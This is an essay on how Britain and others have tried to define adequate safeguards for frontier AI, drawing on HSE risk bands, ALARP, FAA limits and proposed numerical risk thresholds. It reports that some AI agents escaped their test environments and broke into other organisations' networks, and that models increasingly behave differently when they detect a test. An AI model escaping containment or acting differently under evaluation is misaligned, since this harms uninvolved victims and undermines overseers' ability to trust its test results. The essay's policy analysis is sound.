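# Adequate safeguards for transformative AI and how governments have tried to define them

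## What it means for safeguards to be adequate

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect the economy, security and society about as much as the largest past technological changes did. Many governments now expect it, and many have called for safeguards, which are measures that make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Safeguards can be built into the model, adopted by the company that built it, or put in place elsewhere in society. Few governments have said how safe a system must be before a company may train, use or release it.

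In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee expected large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to bring "epoch-defining" changes comparable to the invention of the internet. The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated. It was almost certain that no such threat would materialise within three years and thought it highly likely that none would within ten. It also complained that the government had drifted towards a narrow view of AI safety at the expense of commercial opportunity. The committee still asked for mandatory safety tests of "high-risk high-impact" models, with powers for the state to suspend a release or order a recall, and called it naive to rely on companies' promises.

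These claims are consistent because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. The committee used the scale in the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, and counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It judged such an event unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the peers there were no agreed warning signs of such an event. The case for testing therefore rested at least as much on how little was known about the risk as on any known danger.

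The peers could not supply a pass mark. They conceded that it would be hard to decide where to set one, and left the benchmarks to the AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests the most capable models but has no statutory powers. A test without a pass mark still yields information, but a minister also needs a definition of "adequate" to know when to suspend a release.

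### Being safe and being sure

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. The company can sell access to a model it keeps on its own servers, or publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Internal use is the developer's use of its own model before or without release, including for AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A rule that applies only at release therefore does not cover the strongest systems while they are used only internally.

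Safety engineers usually measure risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's inherent risk, before anyone has added safeguards, from the residual risk that remains once they are in place. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent has a high inherent risk. Training it to refuse, monitoring accounts for suspicious requests and controlling the sale of the ingredients each reduce that risk. Adequacy is a judgement about the residual risk. A weak model with few safeguards and a strong model with many can have the same residual risk, but the strong model's risk stays low only while its safeguards keep working.

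Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is as safe as its makers claim. A careless developer can release a safe model by luck, but nobody would have assurance that it was safe. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the difference. Researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The adjusted models still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have trusted both equally.

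Companies sometimes add safeguards without first showing that a model is dangerous. In 2025, several did so for new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Evidence that frontier models are safe is weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Lords inquiry that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of language models cannot do the same. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues found that developers still could not give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviour. They add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of safety. A government can therefore write a precise limit into law without a reliable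 way to tell whether a model meets it.

### Four questions for any standard

A standard of adequacy has to answer four questions, and a proposal that sounds strict may have answered only two or three of them:

1. How much risk may remain?
2. How strong must the evidence be?
3. When is the evidence due?
4. Who decides?

Permitted risk can be defined as a probability, by comparison with other systems, by the care a reasonable company would take, or as zero. Adequacy also depends on which risks are counted together. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and often don't say how they add up. If ten independent dangers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a year, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in a hundred. A model could therefore pass a separate check for each danger even though nobody had agreed to accept the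 total risk.

Evidence can range from the developer's word, through test results, to a full argument that outsiders have checked. Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as the quality of the evidence. If tests are inconclusive, the model can go ahead when the regulator must prove danger, but not when the developer must prove safety. Inconclusive results are common in the current state of the science, so the burden of proof will decide many cases by itself. A milder way to handle doubt is to demand a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to stay some distance below their own limits, in case the testing was weak, the model improves later or a safeguard fails. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out.

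Safeguards can be assessed before training, at internal use, at release, or afterwards through monitoring backed by a power of recall. There is little to examine early on, and by the time there is more evidence, the model may already have caused some harm. Open-weight models leave fewer options, because a recall order can cover a company's servers but not the copies other people have downloaded. Google DeepMind told the Lords inquiry that the spread of capabilities is irreversible once a model is openly available.

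The company, a regulator, an outside assessor, a court or a legislature could decide whether safeguards are adequate. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers must meet it. Frontier AI companies have largely written their own criteria. Britain's 2023 white paper on AI regulation relied on each sector's existing regulators. There is a real argument for leaving much of the decision to developers, because they know what went into the training data, what went wrong during development and how the model performed on internal tests. But they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs the audit firm Holistic AI, told the Lords that developers may have the skill to build safeguards, while the people who use their models bear most of the social and legal consequences.

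The Lords' proposal covered the questions of authority and timing fairly completely. It would let the government suspend a release, and order a recall if a credible threat appeared later. It called for tests as evidence, with their content to be worked out by AISI with industry, regulators and civil society. It did not specify how much risk would be acceptable.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether safeguards are adequate can make two mistakes, approving a dangerous system or blocking a beneficial one. The committee called avoiding both a "Goldilocks problem" and gave an example of each mistake from the history of the car. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of the new vehicles with a red flag, a precaution that soon looked absurd. Seatbelts were the example of too little caution. They date from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until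 1983.

People who weigh these errors differently will want different standards. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, H the harm from approving it if it is, and B the benefit lost by blocking it if it is not. Approval has the lower expected loss when p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p is below B / (B + H). Someone who thinks the harm would be nine times as bad as the lost benefit should therefore approve at any probability under 10%, while someone who thinks it would be ninety-nine times as bad should refuse at anything over 1%. If both put the probability at 5%, the first should approve the release and the second should refuse it, even though they agree on the facts.

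Real decisions are harder because nobody has a trustworthy estimate of p for a frontier model, and because one error is harder to undo than the other. A regulator who wrongly blocks a system can approve it the next year, but one who wrongly permits an open-weight release cannot take it back. This favours caution, though less than it may seem to, because falling behind is also hard to reverse. The Lords feared that a country too absorbed in safety would do so and come to depend on foreign firms for a critical technology.

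Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and it has risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The British government chose to wait. Michelle Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, accepted in her reply to the Lords that some binding measures would eventually be necessary, but declined to legislate before the government understood the risks and how well countermeasures worked. In October 2025, after a change of government, a parliamentarian asked ministers to assess the case for mandatory testing before deployment. Kanishka Narayan (2025) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*, that testing was still voluntary and that AISI had tested more than 30 models under this system. Whether it was prudent to wait the eighteen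 months between the two replies depends on how one weighs H against B.

Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the Lords inquiry in evidence published by the UK Parliament that there was no "either/or" between safety and innovation, because people will adopt AI only if it is safe and deserves their trust. That is plausible over the long run, since a disaster could harm the industry far more than a delay would. But a regulator who must rule on a particular model with the available evidence still faces a trade-off, because a stricter limit makes approving a dangerous model less likely and blocking a safe one more likely. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is a reason to fund assurance whatever one thinks about the limit.

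### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help criminals attack hospital computers. If this were the only such model in the world, the chance that someone would use it to cause a catastrophe in a given year would be 1 in 100 (the figures here are invented). But a rival already sells an equally capable model, and criminals who want this kind of help have it. Releasing the new model raises the overall yearly chance of a catastrophe by only 1 in 10,000.

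Suppose one country forbids any system whose own risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year, and a neighbouring country forbids any release that adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the risk people already face. A model's own risk could be ten times the first limit while its release adds only a tenth of the second. The first country would forbid the model and the second would allow it, although both regulators have the same evidence and use the same number in their rules.

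Ziosi and colleagues call the added risk "marginal risk" and report that many frontier developers now reason this way, though some measure it against human performance and others against their own previous model or a competitor's product. They worry that the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If ten companies in turn each release a model that adds 9 in 10,000, every model passes the neighbour's test, but together they raise the yearly chance of catastrophe by nearly 1 in 100. In the stricter country, blocking the new model makes people almost no safer while the rival's model stays on sale, so a regulator who wants to enforce the absolute limit has to act against the rival as well.

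## Regulating uses and strengthening defences instead of models

A government worried about attacks on hospitals could leave both models on sale and instead hold each hospital to a security standard, pay for backups and prosecute the attackers. On this view, safeguards are adequate when the residual risk of each use is acceptable, whether or not the model itself passes a test. That risk depends on the controls of the organisation that uses the AI and the defences of everyone it could hurt.

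Stronger defences reduce harm whichever model attackers use, but a large enough rise in attacks can outweigh them. Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts on hospitals a year and 2% succeed, causing 20 break-ins (these figures are also invented). Withdrawing only one of the two models would barely change that. Better security that halves the success rate would cut the break-ins to 10. But if new models then let criminals make 3,000 attempts, the hospitals would suffer 30 break-ins, more than they did at the start.

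### Five principles and no new law

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based its policy on regulating uses. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed to focus on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The minister Michelle Donelan gave the example of a chatbot. Using one to summarise a long article carries very different risks from using the same technology to give medical advice, so a single rule for the underlying model would probably be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second.

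The white paper set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get a remedy

Existing regulators were to interpret the principles in their own sectors. A central government team would monitor the results and look for gaps, but there would be no new AI regulator. The principles had no legal force at first. DSIT expected to add a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, but said it would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked. The duty would have applied only to regulators and created no new obligations for AI companies.

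Regulating uses leaves individual regulators to define most of what counts as adequate. Each regulator decides how much risk may remain and what evidence it requires when somebody applies AI to a particular use. This is reasonable in sectors that already have demanding safety regimes, such as medicine and aviation. However, it leaves a gap for general-purpose models that have thousands of uses or no particular use yet.

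Eleven months later, DSIT acknowledged in its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), that highly capable general-purpose systems were a challenge for a framework based on context. It made a case for "targeted binding requirements" that would hold the small number of organisations developing these systems accountable for making them "sufficiently safe". Sector regulators would still write the rules for uses. DSIT gave no date for the new requirements and did not define "sufficiently safe". Ministers had accepted that regulating uses would not be enough for the most capable models, but they were still unwilling to impose binding requirements soon.

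The Labour government elected that July kept much of the approach. In May 2026, an MP asked how ministers were making sure that companies develop AI responsibly. Kanishka Narayan's answer, reproduced by Westminster Brief, listed AISI, "robust regulation at the point of use" and a growing industry of firms that check AI systems.

### The argument from normal technology

Ministers mostly defended this policy as a matter of timing. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave it a theoretical basis in April 2025. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be small. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They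 offer a worldview and describe what they consider the median outcome, without assigning probabilities. Their case for leaving models largely alone rests on three premises.

1. Harm depends on deployment. AI is a tool, and people and organisations can stay in control of it. What a model does to the world depends on who uses it, for what, and with which checks around it. Phishing is one of their examples: a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, but a spam filter or a bank's payment checks can still stop the fraud.
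2. Diffusion is slow. New methods have to become products, and people then have to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the large economic and social effects take decades, and institutions have time to adapt.
3. Resilience works better than restriction. Nobody knows which dangers will arrive, so governments should reduce that uncertainty and build defences that help in many possible futures. Drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

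The case for resilience depends heavily on AI diffusing slowly. Defences take years to build, so a society can rely on them if it has decades to prepare.

### Who adopts AI first

Diffusion among ordinary employers does seem to need a push. *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) still promoted the goal of making Britain the fastest adopter in the G7. The government planned to train 10 million people in AI skills by 2030 and had delivered 1.7 million courses by April. This is only indirect evidence, but a government would have less need for such a programme if businesses adopted AI as quickly as laboratories improve it.

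Attackers do not face these limits, since a criminal gang has no procurement rules, staff to retrain or regulator to satisfy. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Some of the increase may come from victims who have learned to recognise such attacks, though that is unlikely to explain all of it.

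The tools are also improving fast. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks an AI system could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 this estimate had fallen to under five months, and that AISI found even faster improvement in the strongest models released since. Burnham also read MPs a letter in which AISI warned, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them.

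Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that none of this refutes their forecast about the whole economy, since factories and hospitals can change slowly even as models improve and criminals become more active. But that combination is bad for a policy of resilience, because defences have to spread too. A hospital with ten-year-old software is slow to install security updates for many of the same reasons that it is slow to adopt AI, so the delay that was meant to give institutions time also keeps them vulnerable.

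### How well the defences hold

The best evidence for resilience is that most attacks are still ordinary. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), by the industry body techUK, summarises the annual review that the NCSC published on 3 November 2026. The agency had not observed AI enabling a new class of attack in real incidents, and most successful attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. The UK government had likewise told business leaders in an open letter that the precautions against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones. If so, a company that installs its updates and controls its passwords is protected against much of what attackers can now do with AI, including with open-weight models that no government can recall.

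Defenders can use AI too. By October 2026, two government pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in public systems. A central monitoring service had helped cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, Narayan said in remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

In the same review, however, the NCSC concluded that the threat had grown faster than Britain's defences, and that finding and patching flaws by hand cannot keep up with machines that discover them. In the autumn, people with no hostile intent used OpenAI's technology to find security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The NCSC worked with OpenAI to contain the problem, but 32 government services still went offline for a time, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

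A harder test came in late November, when attackers using AI tools struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials took services offline as a precaution, and some were still down a week later. Payments continued, and Burnham said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. Resilience is meant to produce roughly this result, a serious attack that does limited damage, but relying on it would be uncomfortable if such attacks became routine.

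Defences are harder to strengthen in biology. Engineers can write and distribute a software patch in days, but a new vaccine needs trials and factories. The government's October 2026 spending package included a laboratory to develop medical countermeasures against new pathogens, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory may prove a very good investment, but it will not have a countermeasure ready for every pathogen that somebody might build in the meantime. The argument for restricting what models will help with is therefore stronger for biology than for phishing.

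### What early rules might cost

Donelan objected that early legislation would burden businesses before anyone knew which requirements were useful. Another worry is that small companies could not bear the burden. A compliance process that costs £5 million is negligible for a company that spends billions on computing, but could bankrupt a start-up that has raised £10 million. The Lords committee wanted mandatory tests, but warned about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions could also reduce safety, because if they leave powerful models with a few companies, everybody depends on the same few systems, and a flaw in one of them reaches all its users at once.

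These are good arguments against broad licensing, but they are weaker against the proposal DSIT floated in 2024, which would have applied only to the handful of developers at the frontier. Those companies are already large, and a rule that exempts everyone else does little to protect them from small competitors. Such a rule could still deter a challenger from growing into the regulated group, or from publishing its model's parameters.

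Others stress the benefits a country could lose. In October 2026, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the government's interest in threat detection and incident reporting, but warned against heavy-handed rules that would stifle British competitiveness. When Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was asked in early December whether the law should force developers to allow independent testing, he answered that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, which come mainly from the United States and China. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his view that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having every company and no regulation.

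Reynolds has identified a real risk, but restraint has not protected Britain from it. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Britain had no law requiring tests at the time, and ministers regained AISI's access by negotiating with the White House.

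### Harm that starts with the developer

The premise that harm depends on deployment fits a fraudster or a careless hospital, but it fits the best-known AI incidents of 2026 badly. In those incidents, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' networks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the company notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. TechRadar counts two such disclosures by Anthropic and one each by Meta and Google. No customer had misused AI in these cases, so a hospital or banking regulator could not have prevented them by supervising its sector's use of AI.

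A defender of regulating uses can reply that a company that runs an agent with a route to the internet is using it, whatever the company calls the exercise. The principle then still holds, and the developer is another user, answerable for the damage. This seems right to a point, but someone has to regulate that use. In Britain, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law does not target those who create AI systems.

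Another reply is that stronger defences would have stopped these agents too, since they work against any intruder. But the developer knew about the test and could have contained it, while the victims did not know they were part of it. One OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the breach took months to come to light.

Reynolds replies that most frontier developers are abroad, so no single country can eliminate the risk through legislation. That is a sound reason for Britain to invest in defences, but it is irrelevant to whether an American or Chinese rule for developers would work.

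### The measures of October 2026

Narayan, by then in the cabinet, announced the government's answer at Imperial College London on 12 October. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, wrote that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) were almost all defensive:

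- The government would extend the two pilots and use frontier models to find weaknesses in its own systems.
- The NCSC and AISI would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.
- Ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight.
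- They would also look at how to identify and report near misses.

AISI was meanwhile testing the latest models. The government also promised to support AI verification later, which means checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people. The minister argued that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. This is a good argument for employing experts, but the factory inspectors had a law to enforce against mill owners, and AISI has no equivalent for AI developers. Narayan told those companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but left each of them to decide what "adequately" meant.

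Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, noticed how often the government said only that it would consider, explore or look at things. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, she objects that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting, the most modest idea, might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to the companies whose AI agents caused the incident.

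Within weeks, the government went somewhat further and tabled a new clause for the Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. *Cyber security* (Miller) describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, with reporting of near misses still voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in a November debate for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to write to her.

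## Tolerable risk, in numbers and under British safety law

In October 2026, Narayan told AI companies to withhold any system they could not adequately control. Older industries had been working on a definition of "adequately" for decades. Aircraft makers must keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below a stated figure. British employers must go further and keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Either approach could apply to AI, but both depend on estimates of risk, and the estimates for frontier models are poor.

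### One in a billion flight hours

The American limit for airliners appears in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), which is guidance for manufacturers on proving that an aircraft's systems are safe. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Every such failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, which is equivalent to at most about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

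The figure comes from a rough calculation from the 1960s. The British officials who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of those accidents began with a fault in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should together cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, which came to one in a billion flight hours.

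The officials began with a total and divided it, whereas frontier AI companies often set no total at all.

The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on the number alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA applies its figures only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable", a term that fits a hydraulic pump with a long service record much better than a new language model.

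### Three bands of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sets its limits by the danger to people. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gave these figures for one person's risk of death in a year:

| Band | Members of the public | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 |
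| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 1 million |

HSE would rule out an activity in the top band whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. It does not usually require further risk reduction in the bottom band. People tolerate risks in the middle band for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, provided the operator assesses the risk properly, reviews it periodically, and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

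These figures are guidelines, and HSE admits that the upper limits rarely constrain anyone. Construction is one of the more dangerous industries, yet about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work in 1999–2000, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Most British employers are therefore already well under the limit, and what they must do depends mainly on the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

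A limit on each person's risk can miss a disaster that kills many people at once, so HSE has a separate criterion for those. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure reflects the risk from the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after the operators had made improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. In its 1992 document on nuclear power stations, HSE had also reported that regulators were extending the approach to other industries but did not expect the same limits to fit them all.

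The choice between the two measures would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10,000 people in Britain. That is one expected death a year, which, spread evenly over about 70 million people, gives each person a yearly risk of 1 in 70 million, far inside the broadly acceptable band.

The system fails the disaster criterion, however. HSE's document has no figure for 10,000 deaths, but if the permitted chance falls in proportion to the death toll, the limit of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths becomes 1 in a million for 10,000 deaths. The system is a hundred times over that limit. A law that capped only individual risk would allow the system, so a numerical limit for AI would also need to cover the number of deaths in a single event.

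### The coal mine and the duty to do more

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. A section of underground roadway in a coal mine had collapsed and killed a man named Edwards, and his widow sued. According to *Reasonably Practicable*, a presentation on the case by the Barbados Labour Department, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

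The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The legal charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains, in a summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. Under this test, the owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

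The word "gross" makes this stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. A company that weighed costs and benefits equally would not spend £3 million to prevent £2 million worth of harm. Under ALARP it probably would have to, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended duties of this kind to employers in general. Section 2 protects their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 protects other people the business might endanger. If a prosecutor shows that an employer failed to ensure safety, section 40 requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Inconclusive evidence about the cost of a precaution therefore counts against the employer.

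HSE's test of gross disproportion is widely used, but its legal basis is limited. The safety magazine SHP points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act by 25 years. HSE concedes in guidance for its inspectors that the courts have said little about what the duty means.

As worded, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covers an AI developer in Britain as much as a mine or a chemical plant. A developer could breach it without anyone being hurt, because the Court of Appeal held in 1993, in a case about the Science Museum, that "risk" in that section means the possibility of danger. But the Act concerns health, safety and welfare, so it would not cover a purely financial disaster. The Health and Safety Executive also expects employers to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, so a developer could argue that nobody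 had foreseen what its new model would do.

Inspectors usually compare what a company does with established good practice, and they explicitly weigh risk against cost only where no good practice resolves the question. Frontier AI is too new to have much established good practice. A developer also could not defend a weak safeguard by showing that its rivals use the same one, because HSE does not assume that a universal practice is a good one.

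When HSE judges whether a safeguard is reasonably practicable, it disregards what a particular company can afford, so a start-up has the same duty as a giant. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* lets a company count only its own costs. A developer that delayed a medical model for three months to improve its monitoring could count the sales it lost, but not the harm to patients who would have had better diagnoses. HSE does consider an activity's benefits when it asks whether people tolerate the risk at all, but it doesn't count the benefit the public loses by waiting when the question is whether to add a safeguard. This makes ALARP more cautious than the phrase "reasonably practicable" suggests.

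### What the duty would cost

HSE illustrates the calculation with a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is valued at only £9,283. HSE multiplies this by 10 to allow for gross disproportion, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

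The same method works for the AI system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people. Suppose a safeguard would halve that chance.

1. Without the safeguard, the expected toll is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one death a year. With it, the toll is half a death a year, so the safeguard averts 0.5 expected deaths.
2. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the safeguard is worth £1 million a year.
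3. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must pay for the safeguard unless it costs more than about £10 million a year.

The £2 million is an assumption. HSE used about £1 million in 2001 and £1.34 million in 2003. The factor of 10 is at the top of HSE's usual range. HSE has no formula for the factor, but some of its inspectors start from figures it gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

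The probability is much harder to pin down than either of those numbers. If it is wrong by a factor of 100, the limit on spending moves by the same factor:

| True yearly chance of the event | Expected deaths averted a year | Value of the safeguard a year | Most the company must spend a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | £100 million | £1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | £1 million | £10 million |
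| 1 in 1 million | 0.005 | £10,000 | £100,000 |

The spending the duty requires might not cover one engineer at the bottom of the table but would fund a large research programme at the top. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by this much about a frontier model. HSE observes that uncertainty is generally greatest for rare events with severe consequences.

HSE's rule for such doubts favours safety. HSE expects companies to vary the uncertain figures and see whether the answer changes. If an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, a company that rejects a safeguard for being twice as expensive as the limit has not made a compelling case, unless it has already used the most cautious figure. If the input could be wrong by a factor of 100, the rule, applied literally, would let the company reject the safeguard only if it cost more than £1 billion a year. HSE had smaller errors in mind,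 and a court might well reject that result, but not knowing the risk would still be a poor reason for doing less.

When the probability is too uncertain to use, HSE can assume a credible bad scenario and regulate as if it were true. For example, it treats a chemical that might cause cancer as one that does. Some AI companies did something similar in 2025, when they added safeguards against biological weapons after inconclusive tests.

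Spending the full £10 million would not necessarily make the system acceptable, because HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis justify an intolerable risk. The safeguard would still leave a 1 in 20,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, which is 50 times the limit obtained by extending the Canvey Island figure. The company would have to find much stronger safeguards or stop.

### Proposals for numerical AI limits

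Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked whether limits like these would work for AI. By then several companies had named abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without more protection, but none seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The paper suggests that such a limit could forbid a model from raising the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points, but it leaves both numbers open.

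The best argument for a limit of this kind is that a company sets it before it knows how its model will turn out. Once the money is spent and a competitor is about to launch, almost any risk can start to look acceptable. A limit on risk also lets engineers replace today's safeguards with better ones, whereas a law that prescribed particular safeguards could lock in bad ones.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low ones. A conveniently low estimate is hard to challenge when honest experts differ by a factor of 100. Someone also has to decide how much harm to accept in return for the benefits, and expertise in AI does not settle that. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make this decision. British regulators have not made it, and a House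 of Commons committee has complained about this.

The paper recommends a compromise in which companies use a limit on risk to help decide which abilities in a model call for stronger safeguards, and then base most decisions on those abilities, which are easier to test. To take an invented example, suppose the limit on the chance of a successful AI-assisted biological attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, about ten people a year would attempt one, and a certain level of skill in the model would give each of them a 1 in 100 chance of success. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 10. To meet the limit, the safeguards must stop all but one in every 1,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed.

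The developer can now test whether the model has that level of skill and whether the safeguards are that reliable. But the calculation still depends on the guess that ten people would try. If 1,000 people would try, the same safeguards leave a yearly chance of about 1 in 100, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

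In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes giving numerical risk limits more authority, and imagines that the American government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. A board with legal powers would set the acceptable level of each risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every stage. Developers who could not show that they were within the limits would have to stop, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects that pauses would probably be necessary. A single national project would at least prevent domestic rivals from gaining an advantage by adopting laxer limits.

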